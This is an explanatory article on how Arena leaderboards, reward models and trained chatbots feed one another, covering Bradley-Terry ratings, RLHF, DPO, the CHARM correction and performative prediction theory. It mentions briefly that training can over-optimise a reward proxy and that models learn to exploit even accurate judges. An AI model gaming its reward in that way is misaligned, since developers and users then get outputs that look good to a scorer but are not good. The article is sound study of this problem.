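# Performative feedback loops between leaderboards, reward models and the models they rank

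## How do leaderboards, reward models and language models feed one another?

A language-model leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI chatbots. One kind, the arena, ranks them by popular vote. People read two anonymous answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and a statistical model turns all the picks into one rating per chatbot. Developers also turn people's preferences, sometimes including an arena's votes and ratings, into rewards for training new chatbots. People then vote on the new chatbots in the arena, which produces new votes and ratings for further training.

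Training on what people like is a large part of why chatbots are pleasant to use. If there is a problem, it comes from using the same preferences both to build the models and to grade them.

### One vote

The largest arena is now called Arena, and was formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. In its main mode, a visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters over time, describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

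Arena asks voters to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, explains that a crowd of strangers will never share one grading scale, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a vote records only that one person preferred one answer to another on one prompt, not whether that answer was more accurate, friendlier or just longer.

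### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gives each competitor a single number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two competitors' numbers. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from Elo, the rating system that chess players use. They make a 400-point lead worth ten-to-one odds.

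If A trails B by 80 points, its chance of winning any given vote is 1/(1 + 10^(80/400)), or about 38.7%. Gaps that look decisive in a table often leave the lower-ranked model a substantial chance of winning. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first leaderboard, based on about 4,700 votes. In it, 311 points separated the first of nine models from the last, but by the same formula the last would still win about one vote in seven against the first.

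To get the ratings, Arena looks for the set of numbers that makes the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Some pairs meet more often than others, so the calculation gives each vote less weight the likelier its pairing was, and the ratings come out roughly as if every pair had met equally often. Arena began with Elo's own procedure, which updates the ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for a chess player who improves. Most language models are fixed objects, though, and the order of the votes shouldn't matter, which is the main reason for the switch that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that December. (LMSYS is the research group that ran the site at the time.)

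Only the differences between these ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model changes no prediction. A rating therefore gives a model's position among the models and voters of the day, not an absolute measure of quality. The method also puts all disagreement on a single scale. If programmers prefer A and poets prefer B, the ratings reflect a compromise that depends on how many of each voted. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that real votes need not satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption. Their confidence intervals remain valid without it, but the rating is then only the best one-number summary of more complicated preferences.

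### Reward models

The same equation appears in training. After a language model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus, developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. One part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions; collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them; and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

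A reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are triples: a prompt $x$, the answer $y^+$ that a person preferred and the answer $y^-$ that the person rejected. Training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

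Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

An arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit one score per language model. A reward model built on the same formula gives one score per answer, including answers to prompts that nobody has voted on. A reward deficit of 0.46 implies the same 38.7% chance of winning as a deficit of 80 rating points. Because the two scales convert in this way, researchers can correct a reward model's scores until they agree with a leaderboard, as *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does with Arena's ratings.

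With the reward model in hand, the developer has the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

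Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and *VRM* (2026) describes $\beta$ as balancing the reward against that distance. A developer can also use the reward model more simply, by generating a batch of answers and keeping only the one with the highest score, either to show to a user or to use as a new training example.

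Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and warns that training can over-optimise it. More generally, under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The loop uses the reward model as a proxy for votes, and votes as a proxy for quality.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets a similar result with less machinery, and many of the experiments on arena votes use it. The trick is algebraic. The objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

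$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Turn the equation round and the reward becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

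$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization trains a language model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reported results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning, which made preference training practical for groups without a large lab's engineering resources.

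DPO still needs labels for which answer was better, and these can come from a person or a reward model. Zhu and colleagues used a reward model to label the pairs, then ran DPO on those labels. So training a model with DPO can still involve a reward model.

### Arena's history and business

Arena started in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under LMSYS. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study critical of the platform, describes LMSYS as a collaboration among several universities. In September 2024, Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that the researchers founded a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in spring 2025, with LMArena as its brand. Arena announced its present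 name on January 28, 2026.

The platform had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By June 2026, it had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos.

In September 2025 the company began to sell a service, AI Evaluations, to model developers and other businesses. Buyers get detailed evaluations based on the community's votes, with samples of the underlying feedback. By June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, meaning recent income scaled up to a full year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that customers pay by use, so the income doesn't recur automatically. Some of the customers are the developers whose models Arena ranks. LMArena promised at the launch that every model would go through the same process regardless of commercial interest.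 The launch announcement also says that labs use the feedback to improve their models, which may matter more for the loop.

### Once round the loop

The visitor acts first and sees the least. They see a prompt and two answers, and learn the models' names only after voting. Arena chooses the pairing under rules it set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Every pairing includes at least one publicly available model, at least a fifth of pairings involve only public models, and new or leading public models may appear more often than the rest. Arena sees everything at this stage, including which model gave each answer.

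Arena then fits the ratings and publishes them. Outsiders can check much of this, because LMArena released the ranking code and anyone can run it on public sets of votes. It is less clear how much of the current leaderboard they can rebuild. In a superseded version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but the April 2026 version mentions only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

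Developers then turn preferences into rewards. Some of the data they can use is public. By April 2025 LMArena had released more than 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes. Other data goes only to developers with models on the platform. When a developer tests an unreleased model, Arena shares conversation data with that developer, which it says is "to help them improve their models". Under Arena's earlier rules, this could include up to 20% of the votes from a private test, sometimes with the opposing model's name removed. Outsiders mostly can't see what developers do with the data, and for closed models this is the link in the loop that the public knows least about.

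The developer then trains new models and can enter several variants under codenames. Arena keeps each variant in play until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, and reports the result privately to the developer. The public sees only the rating of the variant that is released. This creates a second feedback path that needs no reward model, because a developer can keep the variant voters liked best without training on any votes. Such tests are common. By April 2025, the platform had counted over 300 of them, compared with about 400 public models.

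Once the new model is released, visitors vote on how it compares with the others. The set of competitors has changed, and the voters may have changed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen.

A small version of this cycle is routine inside a single lab. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can refine a reward model with answers from the updated language model and new human feedback on them. The lab sees every stage and can stop at any time. No one has the same oversight and control in the public loop, where rival developers respond to the same leaderboard and each sees only part of the data.

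### Three neighbouring problems

People often lump the loop together with other ways in which a score can mislead, and the remedies differ enough that the confusion matters.

Test-set contamination happens when a fixed test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. Chiang and colleagues built Arena partly to avoid this, and fresh prompts from live users do help a lot. But they don't stop the feedback loop, because the judges' taste stays much the same even when all the prompts are new, and models learn that taste in training.

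Ordinary overfitting is more similar to this loop. A model overfits when it fits the quirks of one sample and does worse on a new sample from the same source. The remedy is to collect new data. In the loop, new data may only confirm the result, because the model does win more votes and because the earlier ranking helped to shape the models it now competes against. A model that a developer has tuned to the kinds of prompt Arena's visitors like to type is a borderline case. It would do well on new Arena votes but might do poorly everywhere else. Whether that counts as overfitting depends partly on how the term is defined, but the loop can naturally produce such a model.

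Vote fraud differs from the feedback loop because it requires someone who intends to cheat. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on over 100,000 public Arena votes and found that a single kind could lift a model by 15 to 20 places, and a combination by as many as 45. The feedback loop would run just as well if every voter were sincere and every developer followed the rules, so better fraud detection would not slow it.

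### What the loop might do

Leaderboard rankings may be self-fulfilling, meaning that they help to bring about the order they show. Fleisig and colleagues note that leaderboards influence which models people use, where funding goes and how much developers earn. A high rank could therefore bring a developer more users, money or data, which the developer could use to build a better next model. Theorists use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change the data they are later judged on, and have developed mathematics to study them.

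The loop might also make models from different developers sound alike. If voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points, training on their votes would push every developer's models towards that style. Arena publishes ratings with a statistical adjustment for style, which suggests that its staff take this effect seriously.

Validity is the degree to which a ranking supports the conclusions people draw from it. A company that picks the top model for its customer service desk assumes that models that win more votes from anonymous visitors also tend to be more useful at that desk. This may have been a reasonable assumption when nobody trained models to win votes. It could become less reasonable as more developers do, even if voters are honest and the rankings are calculated correctly.

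These effects can occur separately. A ranking could be self-fulfilling and still accurate if the leader's extra resources go into real improvements. Models could also converge on a style because most people find it easiest to read, in which case rewarding that style would not make the ranking less accurate.

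## How does a ranking get into a reward model?

The most direct route is CHARM, a method that Zhu and colleagues first posted in April 2025 and revised in March 2026. It retrains a reward model so that its scores imply roughly the same win rate between two models as their arena ratings do. Less directly, some developers train reward models on votes that Arena has released, and some use only the prompts. Many also grade their models with automatic judges that have been validated mainly by their agreement with an arena.

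### The bias that CHARM corrects

Zhu and colleagues used five open reward models to score 24 language models' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. Models with higher arena ratings generally got higher scores. The main exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that researchers had trained further with SimPO, a relative of DPO. It ranked ninth of the 24 by arena rating, but some reward models scored it above much stronger models.

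Zhu and colleagues use the term "model preference bias" for a reward model's tendency to score certain language models' answers higher than people's votes justify. The bias doesn't seem to be limited to one model. When they scored all 228 models on AlpacaEval's list, small models that had gone through preference optimisation did far better than their size would suggest. They suspect that shared datasets or training methods are the cause, though they did not test this. The suspicion is reasonable, because a language model trained on much the same preferences as the reward model has, in effect, been trained to write what that reward model scores highly.

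### How the correction works

CHARM starts with an overvalued model, O, and a reference model, R. Both answer the same $N$ prompts and the reward model scores every answer. Averaging the win probabilities that the score gaps imply gives the reward model's win rate for O:

$$\hat{P}(O) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^O - s_i^R\big)$$

The two arena ratings imply a win rate as well, $P(O)$, through the rating formula. CHARM adds one constant, $\Delta$, to all of O's scores, and chooses it to bring the two win rates as close together as possible:

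$$\min_{\Delta}\;\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R\big) - P(O)\Big)^2$$

Suppose O has a rating of 1200 and R a rating of 1280, which implies that O should win 38.7% of the time. Suppose also that there are only three prompts, and that the reward model scores O above R by 2, 1 and 0.2 on them. Those gaps correspond to win probabilities of 88%, 73% and 55% for O, an average of 72%. Adding an offset of about -1.58 to each gap gives 0.42, -0.58 and -1.38. The probabilities become 60%, 36% and 20%, and their average is 38.7%, which matches the ratings.

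CHARM next uses the adjusted scores to relabel the answers. O's answer was preferred on all three prompts before the correction, but only on the first afterwards. Nobody rereads the answers at this stage. The labels flip where O's lead was smallest, which is a sensible guess about where the reward model went wrong. If O did write the better answer to the second prompt, the new label for that prompt is wrong.

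The last step is to retrain the reward model on the new labels, and the method depends on it. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model compares several answers from the same language model. Adding $\Delta$ to all of them changes nothing, because

$$(s_1 + \Delta) - (s_2 + \Delta) = s_1 - s_2.$$

A reward model's input is also only text, without the author's name. To fit the new labels, it has to learn features of the writing that separate O's answers from R's and give those features lower scores. It can then apply the same penalty to answers from any model.

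Zhu and colleagues measure the original problem with what they call the mismatch degree:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat{P}(O) - P(O)}{\max\big(P(O),\, 1 - P(O)\big)}\right|$$

The denominator is the largest gap that could occur, so the scale runs from 0 to 1. In the example above, the mismatch degree is (0.72 - 0.387)/0.613, or about 0.54, and the offset reduces it to roughly zero.

In the main experiment, O was Gemma-SimPO, rated 1216, and R was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, rated 1273. At those ratings, Gemma-SimPO should have won about 42% of comparisons. A popular reward model from the Skywork series had a mismatch degree of 0.639, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79% for Gemma-SimPO. The error was large and in the direction that favors models trained on rewards.

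### What improved

The main test was RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can pick the correct answer from a pair when the errors are subtle and the writing style varies. The more elaborately formatted answer is wrong in the hard comparisons and correct in the easy ones. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after CHARM.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Chat | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
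| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7 → 73.9 | 47.5 → 49.3 | 88.4 → 89.4 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 → 64.5 | 44.9 → 45.4 | 86.5 → 87.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8 → 63.2 | 37.5 → 36.3 | 88.3 → 89.5 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 49.6 → 48.3 | 82.2 → 84.9 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 → 60.2 | 37.1 → 34.8 | 90.7 → 92.1 |

The relabelling caused Skywork's jump in the Chat category, since retraining on the same 20,000 prompts with the original labels moved that score only from 68.7 to 68.9. Averaged over all of RM-Bench, the gains were smaller, at 1.6 points for Skywork and 0.74 across the five reward models.

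CHARM also changed which styles the labels favoured. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in Skywork's preferred answers as in its rejected ones; afterwards, the ratio was 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from about 1.25 to 0.87, while the ratio for length barely changed. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as implicit calibration, in which the reward model loses stylistic biases that nobody had to list in advance. They also found that the reward model's average scores varied less between plain and elaborate versions of answers.

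However, 0.61 isn't neutral either. The labels went from favouring emojis to penalising them, because the offset marks down whatever Gemma-SimPO did more often than GPT-4o-mini, and the method has no standard for how many emojis an answer should have. The table also shows that all five reward models improved on the easy comparisons, where style favours the right answer, but three got worse on the hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer. The claim that CHARM reduces sensitivity to style therefore looks sound for Skywork but doubtful for some of the others.

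The mismatch degree is meant to help developers decide when correction is worthwhile. Across eleven pairs of language models, all scored by the Skywork reward model, it correlated at 0.747 with the improvement on RM-Bench. Six of those pairs include Gemma-SimPO, and all six have a mismatch above 0.5. Among these six, the correlation is close to zero, judging by the published figures. The metric therefore seems good at separating pairs that need correction from pairs that don't, but poor at predicting which of the bad cases will benefit most.

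Finally, Zhu and colleagues used the corrected reward model to train Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. They tested it on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows explicit instructions. The trained model scored 0.9 to 2.8 points higher than its starting version across IFEval's four metrics. DPO with the uncorrected labels barely changed the scores and lowered one of them.

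These gains are encouraging, but the test favoured CHARM. Each DPO pair contained one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from Gemma-SimPO, the same two models whose relative standing CHARM had just corrected. The new labels trained Qwen to imitate GPT-4o-mini more often, and that alone might explain the improvement. A harder test would use pairs in which Qwen wrote both answers. Any offset between models would then cancel out, so only what the reward model had learned about the text could help. IFEval also doesn't measure human preferences, and Zhu and colleagues did not enter the trained model in an arena, so we don't know whether voters would like it more. They also ran the process only once, so they did not test whether reward models would come to overvalue a model trained on the corrected rewards.

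### Should a reward model reproduce the ratings?

CHARM assumes that an ideal reward model's scores should track an arena's ratings, because those ratings come from real people's votes on real people's prompts. A reward model that predicted every vote correctly would get the win rates right, and therefore the ratings. But a reward model can also get the ratings right without being good at judging answers. For example, it could recognise the style of a highly rated model and give that style high scores, even where the answer is wrong.

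In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. In every case, the language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the language model to prefer the top answer to a lower-ranked one. They then put all nine trained models into Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes on them and a few unaltered models.

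The best of the nine trained models reached a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the original model. Four rated slightly below the original, within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes, meaning how often it picked the answer a person had picked, predicted how well its trained model did. How closely the reward model reproduced the arena's ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with that result.

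That counts against CHARM's premise, and it fits the algebra. During training, the reward model compares answers from one language model, so knowing which models are generally better helps little. But nine reward models is a small sample, and Frick and colleagues used only one base model and one training method. They also compared existing reward models without adjusting any to fit the ratings, so their result doesn't show that such adjustment is useless. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports an experiment in which the judge with the best accuracy on a fixed test was not the best one to train against, perhaps because language models learn to exploit even accurate judges.

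The assumption also depends on there being one human preference to reproduce. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 10,794 arena votes on creative and everyday prompts with no technically correct answer. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 50 and judged both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases. The team then had GPT-4o suggest reasons why someone might prefer each answer, and found practically no difference between the reasons that favoured winners and those that favoured losers, with some voters wanting detail and others brevity.

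Jia and colleagues trained reward models on the arena's votes together with a stated criterion, such as a preference for short answers, and used them to produce leaderboards that a reader can customise. Leaderboards based on contradictory criteria rank the language models in nearly opposite orders. On prompts where voters' criteria conflict, a reward model that matches the arena's ratings may therefore suit few of the voters.

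There is still a decent case for CHARM. If reward models overvalue language models that trained on rewards, developers who rely on reward models alone will keep reinforcing the error. Arena ratings come from people, so they add evidence that doesn't depend on reward models. The method uses these ratings sparingly, since a single target win rate corrects the labels on 20,000 prompts, and it isn't sensitive to their exact values. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer ratings, in which the gap between the two models had shrunk from 57 points to 38, Skywork's average on RM-Bench was 71.4 instead of 71.5. Moderate errors in a rating should therefore do little damage, at least in one round. An error that all voters share, such as a preference for certain formatting, would still carry over into the reward model.

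The mismatch also varies by type of prompt, so a single offset corrects it imprecisely. For Skywork, the mismatch ranged from 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions, and fitting a separate offset for each type of prompt raised the RM-Bench average by another 0.9 points.

### Training on released votes

Zhu and colleagues also trained the Skywork reward model directly on votes instead of using ratings, with a public set of about 55,000 arena votes. Its RM-Bench average fell from 69.9 to 60.4 and its score on safety questions from 95.9 to 71.7. The mismatch degree dropped only to 0.459, whereas CHARM had cut it to 0.03. They explain that public votes include few contests involving the models that need correcting, while a rating combines evidence from many opponents. But RM-Bench mostly rewards correct answers, and voters may want something else. A reward model that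 does worse on RM-Bench could still predict votes better, which is what Frick and colleagues found to matter in an arena.

NVIDIA has disclosed using arena votes in several of its models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained the reward model on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences), a commercially usable part of a release of about 140,000 arena votes, and synthetic safety data. This reward model is generative: it is a language model that reasons in words about two answers before scoring them. It rates the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, then compares the two on a scale from 1 to 6. Training penalizes it in proportion to how far these scores are from the labels.

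NVIDIA then used the reward model to train the assistant on the same prompts, with the assistant writing 16 answers to each. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgements, so the developers arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. They also added a bonus for brevity because responses had been getting longer, mostly in the hidden reasoning before the answer. In this case both votes and prompts were used in training, but they were mixed with other data, so it is hard to say how much of the finished model's behaviour comes from arena voters.

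The same votes also shaped other models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the Nano dataset, including the arena votes. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, arena votes and newer human preferences, and used it through most of its reinforcement learning and in a separate final stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training Super's larger successor with several rounds of RLHF, with a check on internal chat benchmarks and new data after each round. Such repeated training is normal in industry, so the lack of a multi-round test of CHARM is a practical gap.

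A generative reward model may avoid some of the bias that CHARM was built to fix. Zhu and colleagues had six generative judges compare Gemma-SimPO with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. A judge trained on preference pairs had the largest mismatch, 0.525, while the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had 0.07 without any correction from ratings. NVIDIA built its judge for Nano and Super on a larger Qwen3 reasoning model. Starting from a reasoning model doesn't make the votes the judge learned from less partial, but it may reduce the need for a correction from ratings.

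### Borrowing only the prompts

An arena's prompts are useful even without the votes, because they show what people ask. *R-Align* (2026), a study of generative reward models, took its training prompts from Arena's public preference data and had its own reward models judge the answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists prompts from LMSYS among the sources for its synthetic preference data, for which a language model or a reward model chose the better answer.

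This route brings the arena's mix of questions into training, but not voters' preferences or ratings. It can still tune a model somewhat to the arena's visitors, though much less than the other routes can. It also has an innocent use, because developers want to train on realistic questions.

Some developers consider this data but don't use it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, compared three public datasets as sources of prompts. Arena's had by far the longest answers, and the reward model gave high scores to both answers in each pair. The published training run used prompts from a different dataset, but the developers still checked their model's reward every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that originated in arena data.

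### Judges and benchmarks that agree with an arena

Collecting thousands of votes on every trial version of a model is slow, so developers use benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in which a language model replaces the human voters. A common argument for trusting these benchmarks is that their rankings agree closely with an arena's. Zhu and colleagues, for example, chose AlpacaEval partly because it has a 98% rank correlation with Chatbot Arena.

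A high correlation with voters' rankings can hide many individual disagreements. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with Arena-Hard's instructions. Its ranking of 20 language models had a correlation of 0.967 with the voters' ranking, but it agreed with individual voters only 67% of the time. This is possible because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but disagreements that always favour the same kind of model don't cancel out. AlpacaEval gave Gemma-SimPO a score of 72.4%, the highest of the 24 models in Zhu and colleagues' study, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 57.5%. Arena's voters rated GPT-4o 69 points higher than Gemma-SimPO. Gemma-SimPO had been trained on preferences, so the judge failed on the kind of model that a developer who trains on preferences most needs it to judge correctly.

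An arena's ratings help to decide which of these judges people trust, even if no votes are used in training. The judge's preferences can still influence a model, because a developer may keep the version that the judge scores highest or have a language model label the preference pairs used for training. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset in this way. Nemotron 3 Nano used arena material in both training and evaluation. Arena votes helped to train its reward model, and its developers reported its score on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge, as evidence of its quality as a chatbot.

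Fixed benchmarks can also be adjusted to match preferences. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) weight each question in existing tests of knowledge and reasoning so that the scores put models in a desired order. They learn the weights from some models and test them on others. For models with over 70 billion parameters, one version ordered 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the unweighted questions. With a different target, the figure was only 62%, no better than picking the single most suitable task.

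In these experiments the desired order came from reward models, which scored each language model's answers to IFEval, although in principle it could come from an arena. So here the reward models influence a ranking, and this affects training only if a developer then optimises for the new benchmark. If the reward models have the bias that CHARM identifies, the reweighted benchmark will presumably have the same bias.

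### A leaderboard for every prompt

Questions about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so the best model for SQL may rank far from the top overall. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and predict every competing model's rating on it. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose ratings depend on the prompt. Unlike a reward model, it rates specific, named models without seeing their answers. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models, several times as many votes as the public could download at the time.

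The team used it to build a router, which sends each prompt to whichever model it predicts will do best. In January 2025 they entered the router in Chatbot Arena as if it were a model. It chose among 34 existing models and took first place with a score of 1389, 25 points above the best of them. The team trained the router on votes, but no votes, ratings or prompts went into training the models that wrote the answers. To use the method as a training signal, a developer would need a further step, such as training a new model on the answers of whichever model the method ranks first for each prompt.

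The router's first place in the arena may partly reflect its training on the arena's own votes, but some of the gain carried over to LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. There, the largest version beat every individual model it could choose from. Arena votes evidently contain information about which model is good at what, and a system can use it without training any of those models to please voters.

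## What does the theory of performative prediction say about the loop?

Performative prediction is the mathematical theory of predictions that change what they predict. Applied to leaderboards, its central result is that when each ranking has only a weak influence on later votes, the changes shrink from round to round and the ranking settles. The leader therefore need not keep pulling further ahead, even if a high ranking brings a model advantages that win it more votes. But the ranking can settle far from the truth about which model is better.

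### Bank runs, option prices and law schools

Sociologists had the basic idea long before machine-learning researchers did. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that prompts behaviour which makes it true. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

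Merton's strict definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy would exclude a ranking that widened a real lead, because the ranking was never false. The ranking would still have helped produce the order it showed, so the broader sense of the term is more useful for leaderboards.

Merton's main subject was racial prejudice in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, because people shut out of most jobs could hardly refuse work from an employer facing a strike. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where the unions had begun to admit Black workers. A claim about self-fulfilling rankings needs the same kind of evidence, a case in which the facts change after the prediction does.

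Later scholars kept rediscovering the idea under new names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists several, including "Barnesian performativity", the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's term for cases in which using an economic model makes the economy behave more like the model. His best-known case is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. After traders in Chicago adopted it in the 1970s, market prices moved closer to the formula's, partly because traders were using it. The fit got worse again after the crash of 1987.

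The closest precedent for leaderboards is probably the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. As they explain in *Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, one school can rise only if another falls, so schools put substantial resources into improving their numbers, whether or not this improves the education. Data from 1996 to 2003 show that a school's rank affected where students applied and whom schools admitted. At some schools, this changed the student body enough to affect their later rank. Applicants know a school's rank when they choose, but an arena's voters don't know which model's answer they are reading, so if AI rankings are self-fulfilling, it must be mostly by a less direct route.

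### Predictors that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data that appear once people have acted on a predictor with settings $\theta$. In one of its examples, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. For an arena, $\theta$ would be the list of published ratings, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ would be the votes cast after users, investors and developers have reacted to those ratings.

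Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, meaning the predictor's error on one piece of data $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the predictor itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

When a predictor goes out of date, people usually refit it to the newest data. If $\theta_t$ is in use now, the next predictor, $\theta_{t+1}$, is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that resulted from using $\theta_t$.

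A predictor is performatively stable when it is already the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting it makes no difference. It is performatively optimal when it has the lowest performative risk of any predictor, with each judged on the data its own use would produce. Neither property implies the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that stability is also much easier to check. Checking it only requires refitting the predictor to the current data and seeing whether it changes, while optimality depends on data that would have existed under predictors nobody used.

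Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges under three conditions. The data must not be too sensitive to the predictor: if two predictors differ by some amount, the data they produce may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. The loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the predictor or the data. It must also be strongly convex, which means that, plotted against the predictor's settings, it forms a bowl that curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ everywhere. A steep bowl has a well-marked lowest point, and a small change in the data can't move that point far. Refitting then converges to a single stable point whenever

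$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round reduces the distance to that point to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of what it was.

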